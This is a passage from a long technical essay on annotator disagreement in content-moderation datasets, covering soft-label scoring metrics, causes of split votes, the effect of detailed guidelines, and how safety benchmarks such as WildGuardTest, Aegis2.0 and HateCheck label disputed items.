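Scoring against individual annotators also keeps disputed comments but gives them less weight. With three annotators, labelling a comment correctly rather than incorrectly gains three matching votes if the comment is unanimous but only one if it is split 2–1. This can change a ranking again. Classifier A beat classifier B on the silver set of the ten invented comments, but B matches 21 of the 30 individual votes and A matches 20. Even an ideal classifier would match only 26, so B achieves 81% of the possible score. Gordon and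 colleagues recommend dividing by the ideal score in this way when comparing results from datasets with different amounts of disagreement.

### Predicting the split

A classifier can predict how the votes will split instead of choosing one answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which scored such predictions by Manhattan distance. This is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares, so predicting an 80–20 split when the vote was 60–40 gives a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. For ratings on a scale, the competition used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 5 when everyone chose 6 gives a smaller distance than predicting 1.

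Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose a similar score called soft accuracy. For each label, it takes the smaller of the predicted and observed shares, then adds these values up. With two labels, this equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance between the two sets of shares.

A program can raise these scores by hedging on disputed items, even if it never reads them. The next table shows soft accuracy for the Trento tweets, using Lu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o.

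| Answer | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every tweet | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| The majority label every time | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| The exact vote share every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the split-vote tweets as a whole, always answering 50% scores 0.80, while a classifier that finds the majority label every time scores 0.70. Always answering 50% does poorly on the unanimous tweets, where every annotator chose the same label. Anyone who tests only on disputed items, or collects an unusually large number of them, should therefore publish the score of a constant guess alongside the classifier's.

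Some formulas give vague answers even higher scores. Kurniawan and colleagues compare soft accuracy with a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of shares. When annotators split 50–50 and a model predicts 20–80, soft accuracy is 0.7 but the Jensen–Shannon score is above 0.9, which looks nearly perfect. When annotators are unanimous and a model predicts 50%, soft accuracy is 0.50 and the Jensen–Shannon score is 0.69.

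Manhattan distance can also favor exaggerated predictions. Suppose that 80% of people consider a comment harmful and three of them vote. All three will vote "harmful" about 51% of the time, so a prediction of 100% has a slightly lower expected distance (0.400) than the true figure of 80% (0.410). Cross-entropy avoids this because its expected value is best when a model predicts the true share. But its penalty for a confident mistake is severe, as team Mario's fall in the EXIST rankings illustrates. The Learning with Disagreements organizers used cross-entropy in earlier years but dropped it because of its counterintuitive results.

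A third kind of score, entropy correlation, measures whether a model is most uncertain about the items people disagree on most. A model that always answers 50% gets no credit, because a correlation requires some variation. However, the score does not depend on which label the model rates as more likely, so a model that swapped "harmful" and "safe" in an otherwise perfect set of predictions would still get full marks.

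Comparisons between models also depend on what each was trained to optimize. The PromotionGo team trained its model to minimize the same distance that the organizers used for scoring, and tied for first place on irony detection. This was legitimate, but a model trained on majority labels did not have that advantage. For this reason, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) also uses entropy correlation, which none of its models was trained to optimize. Kurniawan and colleagues trained models on six datasets and found that keeping the split votes usually helped. But when they trained a Llama model on the Trento tweets, keeping the votes improved its scores for predicting vote shares without clearly improving ordinary accuracy or macro-F1.

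Even if a classifier predicts the votes perfectly, the platform must still decide whether to remove the comment. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that soft scores measure how well a model's predicted vote shares match human ones, not how good its decisions are. If a model correctly predicts that 60% of people want a comment removed and 40% want it kept, and the platform removes it, 40% will disagree with the decision.

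### Predicting each annotator

The 2025 competition also asked teams to predict how each annotator would vote. For yes-or-no labels, the score was the average share of votes that a system got wrong. A system can give different answers for different annotators, so a perfect score is possible in principle even when they disagree. This measure could suit a platform where users set their own filters, but it is less relevant to a single decision that applies to everyone.

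None of the competition's four datasets concerned moderation, but the results on irony are a useful warning. The irony dataset had 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, judged by 506 people. The best system got 28.9% of votes wrong. A baseline that always gave the most common label got 31.6% wrong and tied for second place, ahead of several systems that used the text. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the task difficult.

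In moderation, a classifier that always answers "safe" can do far better, because harmful posts are often rare. A low per-annotator error therefore means little unless it is reported with the error of that baseline, and preferably with separate figures for harmful and safe votes.

On a paraphrase task, where the same four people judged every item, the best system's error was 0.080, compared with 0.362 for the constant baseline. But the leading systems on that task used the annotators' written explanations, which a moderation classifier would not have. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well systems predict the judgments of new annotators.

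Lai and colleagues use a more lenient measure, the share of items on which a model chooses a label that no annotator chose. With only two labels, a split-vote item can never count as an error, so this measure, like a gold set, misses errors on disputed items. By this measure, the invented classifier makes one error in ten, on the coffee comment. On a longer scale, a model can avoid errors by choosing popular ratings. In the dataset with about 32 annotators per message, the annotators together used 92% of the available ratings on the average message, so few ratings could count as errors.

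### People as a baseline

A classifier's score of 80% is easier to interpret if one knows how a person would have scored. Researchers can measure this by holding back one annotator's votes and scoring them against the majority vote of the others. This also avoids the bias in the ideal-classifier ceiling, because the held-out vote is not used to set the reference label.

Resnick and colleagues stress that a person and a classifier must be scored against the same reference labels. Suppose that each annotator gives the more common answer 80% of the time, and that a classifier is exactly as reliable. Two annotators will agree 68% of the time, but the classifier will match the majority of three annotators 74% of the time. Comparing those two figures would make the classifier look better than a person, although it is only equally reliable.

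They extend the baseline from one person to a panel. A classifier's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel whose combined votes predict another person's label as well as the classifier does. For an early Jigsaw classifier that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, they calculated a rater equivalence of 7.63, which corresponds to a mix of seven- and eight-person panels, after adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies. Without the adjustment, it was 4.24.

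The result also depends on how the panel combines its votes, and a poor method makes the classifier look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues tested how well Reddit's vote totals predicted which of two images people would prefer. The totals did as well as a panel of about 2.4 people when the panel's predictions took account of how earlier votes had turned out, but as well as a panel of 11.4 people when the panel simply reported its vote shares. With one voter, the simpler method always predicts 100% or 0%, so each wrong guess incurs a heavy penalty.

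An average human baseline can miss mistakes that follow a pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments, counting how often each labeler flagged those that most raters considered non-toxic.

| Labeler | Flagged when the comment had no "you" | Flagged when it had four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One held-out person | 6% | 10% |
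| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |

The person was scored against the other raters and Haiku against all of them, but that small difference could hardly explain the 41-point gap. All seven language models in the study flagged too many comments that addressed someone directly. Haiku, for example, labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but the label changed when "they" replaced "you".

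Overall agreement with the raters did not reveal the problem. Yue and Vance asked Haiku for toxicity ratings and had it flag as many comments as the raters did. Haiku agreed with the raters better than Google's Gemma 3 27B did, with a kappa of 0.31 compared with 0.26. But Haiku's labels showed comments becoming more toxic deeper in a reply thread, where people address one another more often, while the raters' and Gemma's labels showed them becoming slightly less toxic.

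## Why annotators split, and whether stricter rules prevent it

Comment 7 in the invented test set is sarcastic. Annotators A and B called it harmful, and C called it safe. C may have skimmed it or assumed it was two friends teasing each other. C may also have found it rude but too mild to count as harmful, or may belong to a community where people often talk like that. The recorded vote is 2–1 in every case, but the remedies differ. Another careful reader can catch a mistake made by skimming, and the rest of the thread may show whether the two people were friends, but neither is likely to change an annotator's opinion about what counts as harmful.

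Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*. They call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it doesn't. The table applies this distinction to four explanations for C's vote.

| Why C might have dissented | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | C changes the answer on a second reading, or mislabels obvious check items |
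| Missing context | The votes converge once all three annotators have seen the thread |
| A different threshold for harm | C notices the same words as A and B, and is more lenient than they are on many other comments |
| A difference between groups | People who share C's background tend to vote like C, and other people don't |

The last two often overlap, because members of a group may share a higher or lower threshold.

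### Carelessness

If annotators had been guessing, their majority label would be no more useful for training than a random one. *Agreeing to Disagree* tested this by training BERT twice on the same 900 tweets with 3–2 votes, once with the majority labels and once with random ones. Random labels cut F1 from 0.639 to 0.505, which is about chance level. When the training set also included 1,800 clearer tweets, random labels on the 3–2 tweets cut F1 only from 0.745 to 0.719.

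The majority labels therefore carried information, which is evidence against the model in which annotators toss a coin on every hard item. But the test doesn't rule out carelessness. Suppose everyone has the same opinion of every tweet, and each annotator clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. A 3–2 label will still be right 80% of the time, so a classifier can learn from it, even though slips caused every split vote.

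Counting the tweets at each level of agreement is a better test. If slips were the only cause of disagreement and were equally likely on every tweet, the share of unanimous tweets would determine how many 4–1 and 3–2 splits to expect. In the team's sample from OffensEval, 887 of 1,173 tweets were unanimous, which would imply a slip rate of 5.4% per vote.

| Vote | Expected from slips alone | Observed |
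|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 887 | 887 |
| 4–1 | 255 | 173 |
| 3–2 | 31 | 113 |

The tweets received nearly four times as many 3–2 votes as slips alone would produce, so the disagreement is concentrated on particular tweets. Some careless annotators would not explain this if tweets were assigned at random. Some tweets may be easier to misread, but then their wording is part of the cause.

Other evidence also suggests that careless mistakes don't fully explain the disagreement. The team had already discarded work by people who failed its check items, and the annotators of the Arabic YouTube comments contradicted each other more than three times as often as they contradicted themselves. Even a changed answer isn't always a mistake, because people's beliefs about what is toxic change over time, as Zhang and colleagues note.

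### Missing context

The Trento team read through the 3–2 tweets, and many seemed to lack context. In one, the writer regrets not having thrown "this clowns bike off the bridge", and a reader can't tell who the clown is or whether the writer is joking. Others, such as "Amen! Enough of this crap!", expressed anger at nobody in particular. Rhetorical questions were also very common, such as whether the police officer would have treated George Floyd the same way if Floyd had been white.

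The team concluded that the split votes came mostly from real differences in interpretation, but it gave no counts and didn't test whether votes converged when annotators saw the missing conversations. More context would probably help with the bicycle example. It would help less with the question about George Floyd, because readers who know what it refers to can still disagree about whether it is offensive. The team suspected that annotators' opinions about Black Lives Matter and the election influenced some votes.

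Reddit's volunteer moderators have more context than most annotators, because they know their communities and can open the whole thread, but they still overrule one another. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts and comments in 24 communities, and 13.5% of those decisions were in cases where two moderators took opposite actions.

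That figure is a poor estimate of how often two people would disagree. Many of the disputes began when a bot removed something and a person restored it, as when a keyword filter caught a comment whose writer had joked about being a "europoor". Alipour and colleagues report that cases involving a bot account for 46% of the disputed actions, but also that 87% of disputed sequences start with a bot and end with a person. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so the number of disputes between people is uncertain. The figure may also miss disagreements, because a dispute appears in the log only if a second moderator looked at the item, and many of the "undisputed" items may never have been rechecked. The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial.

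Annotators disagreed more about some rules than others. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, accounted for almost 11% of undisputed cases and were rarely in dispute. Annotators can check length by counting characters, but to identify trolling they have to judge what the writer meant, which even the full thread may not reveal.

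### Different thresholds for harm

Annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, with nobody calling it normal, on 405 of the 950 split-vote posts in the HateXplain test set (42.6%). *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* takes this as a sign that annotators agree a post is bad but disagree about where offence becomes hatred.

The published counts give the idea moderate support. A majority called 672 of the split-vote posts hateful or offensive, and the one dissenter chose the other harmful label on 405 of them and "normal" on 267. This is roughly what we would expect if annotators ranked posts by severity in much the same way but set their thresholds differently. Posts with an offensive majority, in the middle of the scale, also had split votes most often, at 68%, compared with 51% for hateful posts and 36% for normal ones. However, at least one annotator chose "normal"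 on the 545 split-vote posts outside those 405, so most of the disputes were about whether the post was harmful at all.

Some of these split votes exist only because of the choice of labels. A test set for a platform that removes both hateful and offensive posts could merge the two labels into "harmful". The 405 posts would then be unanimous, and the gold set would grow from 51% to 72% of the posts.

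HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. For the 405 posts, the study measured how much pairs of annotators overlapped by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.770). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

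Annotators who disagreed had therefore usually noticed the same words, which makes it unlikely that one of them hadn't read the post. This overlap is weaker evidence against other mistakes, because almost any reader would highlight the slur in a short post that contains one, including a reader who then clicks the wrong label. The comparison also leaves out the 545 posts that at least one annotator called normal.

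According to the study itself, three votes per post can't separate real differences from noise, since a 2–1 split "could reflect one annotator misreading the post". Following the same annotators across many posts gives stronger evidence. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's project, one Moroccan annotator labelled far more of the same comments sexist than another did, which occasional misreading can't easily explain.

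*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* recommends replacing the hateful and offensive labels with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5, and predicts less disagreement at the boundary. Annotators might well give closer answers on such a scale, but they would probably give identical answers less often. Unanimous votes were rare in the datasets with severity scales that Lai and colleagues examined, so a benchmark maker who kept only unanimous items would have a very small gold set.

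### Differences between groups

If group differences cause split votes, knowing who the annotators are should help predict how they vote. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that found such differences. In one, people from 50 countries rated how hateful the same social media comments were, and the ratings varied by country. Others found differences by race, age, education and first language.

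*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) studied the DICES chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 104 people. In one conversation, the user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. The exchange seemed unsafe to 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latino raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters.

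With an ordinary panel of three, the label would depend heavily on who was recruited. The majority would call the conversation unsafe about 80% of the time if the panel were drawn at random from people who vote like the Black raters, and 41% of the time if it were drawn from people who vote like the White raters.

This is only one striking example, though, and each of those groups had only about two dozen people. Over all 350 conversations, the researchers measured how well each group agreed with Google's trust-and-safety experts, using a statistic that, like Krippendorff's alpha, is higher when agreement is closer. The scores ranged only from 0.16 for White raters to 0.22 for Latino raters, and a related comparison found that nearly all the differences could be due to chance. Group differences may matter a great deal for a few items even if they matter very little for most. An average over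 a whole dataset could then hide these differences, even though they would determine the labels of the items that concern a particular group.

### Crowd raters and the people who write the rules

Trust-and-safety experts, the kind of staff who write a company's rating guidelines, also labeled these conversations and called half of them unsafe. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' on 34% of the conversations, usually because the crowd was more lenient.

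| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

With 104 voters, a majority is a fairly stable measure of what the crowd thinks, so adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't bring it closer to the experts' view. The crowd and the experts were applying different standards. They agreed least on whether a conversation broke company-specific guidelines, where the agreement statistic was 0.13, compared with 0.40 for political content. In one case the experts objected to a cheerful exchange about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July because fireworks are regulated goods, which an ordinary reader would be unlikely to think of.

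Wang and colleagues prefer to call this a difference in expertise, because the experts know the company's policies and crowd members know from experience which remarks hurt. Each conversation had only one expert label, so we can't tell from the data how often two experts would have agreed.

Unanimous votes in a gold test set show that the annotators agree with one another, but annotators who don't know the policy may all give an answer that the platform considers wrong.

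Reddit's logs contain weak evidence that experience matters. In 11,587 pairs of opposite decisions by two human moderators, the one who acted second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But longer-serving moderators may feel freer to overrule others, and 51 days is a small difference among people whose start dates span 13 years.

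### The case for one right answer

A platform that wants its policy applied could object that most of these annotators judged whether a tweet seemed offensive to them, not whether it broke a rule.

There are good reasons to judge posts by written rules. Users can't follow a standard that changes with the reviewer, and two people who post the same insult should get the same treatment. For this reason, large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use their own discretion, according to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025). Users can also read a written rule, object to it and campaign to change it, which they can't do with the private opinions of unnamed annotators.

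On this view, a split vote means that an annotator misapplied the rule or that the rule was unclear. The platform can fix either problem by retraining the annotator or rewriting the rule, and then label the item again. As split votes become rarer, the gold and silver sets become more alike, and the gap between a classifier's scores on them tends to shrink. If the platform dropped the split-vote items instead, it would lose the evidence of these problems without fixing them.

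Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and the spread of answers is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a standard that someone else has written, and disagreement is a sign that something went wrong. Neither is better in general, but a project should choose one. Many dataset makers don't, so their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one rule.

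To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone judge the same 200 tweets from the collection by Davidson and colleagues. The last column of the table, calculated from the published agreement, shows how often three people from the same group would all have agreed.

| Instructions | Agreement between two people | Fleiss' kappa | Three people unanimous |
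|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 | 61% |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 | 59% |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 | 91% |

With detailed guidelines, 91% of these tweets would have qualified for the gold set, up from about 60%. A short definition did not raise that share, and the people who received it tended to disagree about the same tweets as the people who gave their own views. Many moderation datasets use similarly short definitions, so their split votes may largely reflect personal opinions, even though their makers asked annotators to apply a definition.

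The detailed guidelines in the experiment removed about three quarters of the disagreement, without any extra context or any change in the kind of people who voted. This suggests that carelessness was not the main cause of split votes, unless the longer instructions also made people more attentive.

The result may be weaker on other material. Most tweets in the Davidson collection were offensive but not hateful. If the 200 were similar, a single clear rule that swearing alone isn't hate speech could have settled how to label many of them.

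Röttger and colleagues don't expect guidelines to end disagreement. No set of rules covers every post, so annotators must sometimes use their own judgement, and biases can persist even where a rule applies. They cite work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels without eliminating it.

### Policies written to have one answer

Training CoPE, a small language model that reads a written policy and decides whether a text breaks it, required policies under which every text had a single correct label. If a policy were vague, the model could do well in training by guessing what people generally find offensive, without reading the policy. A ban on "offensive content about protected groups" would be too vague, so a policy could instead ban calls for violence against members of listed groups and define violence.

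They looked for vague wording with a procedure they call binocular labeling:

1. A person writes a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An AI labeling tool labels the same texts under both versions.
3. People review only the texts that received different labels, and revise the policy to remove the ambiguity.
4. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9.

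Chakrabarti and colleagues say that their training method needs policies on which human raters would have an agreement of at least 0.9. But the check in step 4 compares an AI tool's labels under two wordings. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous phrases, but people might still disagree about a text that the tool labels consistently.

The developers also made the task easier by writing policies that don't require annotators to infer the author's intentions or decide whether a claim is true, and by covering only English text with yes-or-no labels. Those choices are reasonable for training a model, but a platform that wants to stop trolling or medical misinformation can't avoid judging intent or truth. The trolling cases on Reddit, for example, depended on the author's intentions. The developers accept that highly subjective categories may not reach the threshold. Their model did worst on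 harassment, with an F1 of 0.73, and they couldn't tell whether inconsistent labels or the difficulty of the category was the cause.

CoPE shows that people can write policies with few ambiguities for some kinds of harm, but not that they could rewrite every moderation policy this way without changing what it forbids.

### Three hundred lines on harassment

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), two researchers at Cisco, tried to cover the hard cases with much longer rules. They used AI to help write a document for each category of harm, with required elements, decision steps, exceptions and worked examples. The one on harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Unlike the CoPE policies, these documents ask annotators to judge intention. One label records whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm,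 and another records whether harmful material appeared.

Human annotators and three language models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) received the full documents and labelled 392 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. The table shows how often three annotators of each kind were not unanimous about intention.

| Category | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
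| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Human annotators agreed on nearly everything in two of the categories, which supports the case for detailed rules. But they split on 30% of the examples in non-violent crime, a broad category that covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, so a long definition alone doesn't prevent disagreement. The experiment didn't have people label with a shorter definition, so it doesn't show how much the long ones helped them.

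Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed. They found that human annotators often filed an item under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when they should have considered each category separately. Annotators also reacted to alarming words without working through the rules, for example by flagging a death threat with no identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda argue that nobody can keep such long rules in mind while labelling, so people fall back on intuition. Unlike random carelessness, this may lead a whole panel to make the same mistake.

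Models from different companies also agreed more often under the long documents than under a one-paragraph definition. On real ChatGPT conversations, disagreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini about harassing intention fell from 22.9 per 1,000 conversations to 0.4. Part of that drop may come from a narrower category, because models that flag fewer conversations have fewer chances to disagree. The documents exclude fiction with no real target and hostility towards the AI, and in some of the harassment tests as few as 16 conversations still counted as harassment.

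The three leading models still had 191 disagreements. When the researchers checked a random sample by hand, most seemed truly ambiguous. The models had cited real but different provisions of the same document. For instance, a rule against slurs could conflict with an exception for educational use. A human judge could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The researchers had tried to set this in advance by marking each category's caution level as "high" or "moderate", but the models interpreted those words differently too. The rules had settled many questions about what counts as harm, but the threshold problem remained because the models could still differ on how much benefit of the doubt to give.

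### Two annotators with one codebook

Majumdar and colleagues kept unusually good records of what happened when people applied a real platform's rules. Both annotators were on the research team and had written the codebook. After labelling the random batch of Bluesky posts, they refined the codebook and used the refined version on the other three batches.

Overall agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.813. But even with the refined codebook, the two annotators disagreed on 16% of the posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and a third annotator settled each dispute. That batch contained many more harmful and borderline posts than the random one, so the larger number of disputes doesn't mean that the refinements failed. Still, the two annotators had helped to write the rules and applied them differently to some of the hard posts.

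The annotators settled two thirds of the disputes in the random batch by discussing them. Some of those disputes probably came from slips or gaps in the codebook, although one annotator may sometimes have given way to the other. Most disputes over the whole project concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, categories that Bluesky itself leaves to human moderators. Its definition of rudeness refers to a lack of "constructive purpose", which readers can easily disagree about. The annotators also saw each post without its thread, and none was a professional moderator, so missing context and inexperience may explain part of the disagreement.

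A second test was less encouraging. Two of the authors judged which of two language models had made the better decision on posts the models had labeled differently under the full policy, with the option of choosing both or neither. Their kappa was only 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the two authors agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. These were some of the hardest posts in the benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence about typical ones, but they are the kind of post that a gold set leaves out.

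*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which rule they applied to each item. This could help show why they disagreed, which a 2–1 vote alone does not. If two annotators cite different rules, the rules probably overlap or conflict. If they cite the same rule and still disagree, they may be reading the post differently or setting different thresholds. If neither can find a suitable rule, the policy has a gap.

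Some disputes may have no answer under the policy, however well the annotators know it. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of moderation cases that combine text and images, trained its expert annotators to recognise such cases and treat them as underdetermined. According to the paper, the training was not meant "to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases". Treating a case as underdetermined is more informative than recording a narrow majority, which looks the same in the data whether or not the policy had an answer.

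### Consistent labels and decisions that people accept

Annotators can agree perfectly about a rule and still dislike its results. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often this might happen. Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so those given detailed guidelines probably held about the same range of opinions as those who gave their own views. In the own-view group, two people disagreed 26% of the time, which means that between about 15% and 25% of all votes went against the majority. If the guidelines group felt the same way, even rules that always matched the majority's opinion would have produced labels that conflicted with at least 15% of the group's personal judgements. The group's 94% agreement rate doesn't measure this conflict.

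A split in personal opinions also doesn't show how many people would reject a platform's decision. Someone may find a post hateful and still accept a rule that lets it stay up, because the rule is clear and applies to everyone. A platform would have to ask users about its decisions to find out whether they accept them, and neither kind of annotation does that.

Consistent labelling is little evidence that a rule is a good one, as the training data for CoPE shows. For each kind of harm, the developers wrote policies from very permissive to very strict and labelled the same texts under all of them, so a text could break one policy and comply with another. They call the wisdom of the resulting decisions "immaterial to the training process". Existing definitions can conflict almost as sharply. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the same 392 items under different definitions of non-violent crime,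 including those published by OpenAI and Meta. Any two definitions led to different labels on between 21% and 59% of the items.

A platform could write a rule that leads A, B and C to all call comment 7 harmful, or one that leads them all to call it safe. Either rule would move the comment from the split-vote items into the gold set, but at least one of the three would still privately disagree with the label.

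## What published benchmarks do with split votes

Two of the three annotators labeled comment 7, the sarcastic "Nice work, genius", harmful. It therefore counts as harmful under a majority rule or a rule that requires only one harmful vote. If a harmful label requires consensus, the comment stays in the test set as safe, because annotator C objected. A rule that keeps only unanimous examples excludes it, and adjudication sends it to an expert.

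The next table applies each rule to all ten invented comments and scores the same invented classifier.

| Rule | Comments kept | Labeled harmful | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Consensus for harm | 10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| One vote is enough | 10 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Unanimity | 6 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
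| Adjudication | 10 | 2 to 6 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.89 |

Accuracy is the same under the first three rules only by coincidence, since the classifier gets a different set of three comments wrong under each. Its precision doubles from the second rule to the third, although both rules keep every comment. Readers therefore need to know how a benchmark labels split votes as well as whether it drops them.

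### Majority labels

Many researchers test guard models on WildGuardTest, which *WildGuard* (2024) introduced. Three crowdworkers judged each of 1,725 prompts and responses and could answer "unsure". The team took the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. The published counts of prompts by category add up to 1,699, so this rule removed about 1.5% of the prompts. The team calls the results "gold labels", but this is a silver set because it keeps items with 2–1 votes.

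Requiring all three annotators to agree would have removed far more prompts than the 26 that the actual rule removed. Fleiss' kappa for harmful prompts was 0.55, and 44% of the prompts are harmful, so chance agreement is about 0.44² + 0.56² = 0.51. On average, two annotators therefore agreed on about 0.51 + 0.55 × 0.49 = 78% of prompts. A unanimous prompt has three agreeing pairs of annotators and a 2–1 prompt has one, so if u is the unanimous share, u + (1 − u) ÷ 3 = 0.78, and u is about two thirds. This estimate ignores the "unsure" votes, but it suggests that a gold version would lose several hundred prompts.

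The team also ran GPT-4 on the finished set and rechecked by hand each item where its answer differed from the label. This can catch errors where two annotators outvoted a careful third, unless GPT-4 made the same mistake. It may also have moved some labels towards GPT-4's answers, which matters because GPT-4 was one of the classifiers tested.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, used majority labels to check Llama Guard, a Meta classifier it needed for its own chatbot safety benchmark. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that three trained annotators judged 1,320 chatbot responses and were unanimous on 1,127 (85.4%). The team kept the other 193 with their majority labels and called all 1,320 labels "gold standard". Llama Guard matched 930 of the 1,320 (70.4%).

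Split votes can explain at most part of Llama Guard's low score. It got 390 responses wrong, and even if those included all 193 disputed ones, all three annotators agreed on the other 197. So its accuracy on a gold version could not have been higher than 82.5%.

### Votes of "not sure"

Some benchmarks let annotators say they are unsure, so they need a rule for counting those votes. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations, including a test set of 1,984. The human-labeled items were meant to have at least three annotations each, and agreement was about 74%. Annotators could choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous items. In every reported experiment, "Needs Caution" counts as safe, so a prompt with one vote for unsafe and two for caution is labeled safe.

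Ghosh and colleagues also describe a stricter version that counts caution as unsafe, which would make the same prompt unsafe. They suggest that a chatbot for gamers could use the permissive version, since gamers would tolerate more dark humour than business customers. This is a sensible way to serve two kinds of platform with one dataset, but they left the results for the stricter version to future work.

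The chatbot's responses were labeled differently. People labeled each conversation as a whole, and if most of them considered it unsafe, three language models voted on whether the response itself was unsafe. The team had chosen those models partly because their labels matched WildGuard's. A guard model's score on these responses therefore partly measures how well it agrees with other models.

Later users of a benchmark may apply their own rules to split votes. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) took the majority label for Aegis 2.0 prompts with several ratings and counted ties as unsafe. Two papers can therefore report results on test sets that have the same name but slightly different labels.

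X-Sensitive, a collection of 8,000 tweets, uses a more unusual rule. In *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) had at least three people answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether each tweet contained drugs, self-harm, profanity or other sensitive content. A tweet got a label if at least one person said yes and nobody said no. The researchers avoided majority voting to make the dataset more realistic and challenging, and to give more weight to catching potentially sensitive tweets.

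The rule does the second of these only for some votes. One "yes" and two "not sure" produce a sensitive label, but two "yes" and one "no" do not, although two of the three annotators considered the tweet sensitive. If "no" was a more common answer than "not sure", as seems likely, the rule reduced the number of sensitive labels. Comment 7 would be labeled not sensitive, so a classifier's flag on it would count as a false alarm.

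The way a benchmark labels split votes may also affect comparisons between models. Antypas and colleagues found that ready-made models such as GPT-4o scored 10–15% below models trained on X-Sensitive. A model trained on these labels can learn that disputed tweets usually count as not sensitive, but a ready-made model cannot. This could explain part of the difference, though trained models also learn many other things about the data.

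### Leaving items out

Among the well-known benchmarks, HATECHECK has the rule closest to that of a gold set. Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 sentences and dropped the 22 on which fewer than four in five annotators agreed. Many of the sentences came from templates in which only the name of the targeted group changes, so deleting only the disputed version would have left one group less well tested than the others. The team therefore deleted every version, which brought the total to 173 sentences (4.4%), most of them not disputed themselves.

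The 4.4% does not count the items the team chose not to write. They tested only kinds of speech on which their sources broadly agreed, and left out humour because people's answers depend so heavily on their values. One campaigner they interviewed called humour "a value judgment thing". A benchmark can therefore avoid most disputes before anyone votes, and those disputes won't appear in a count of deleted items.

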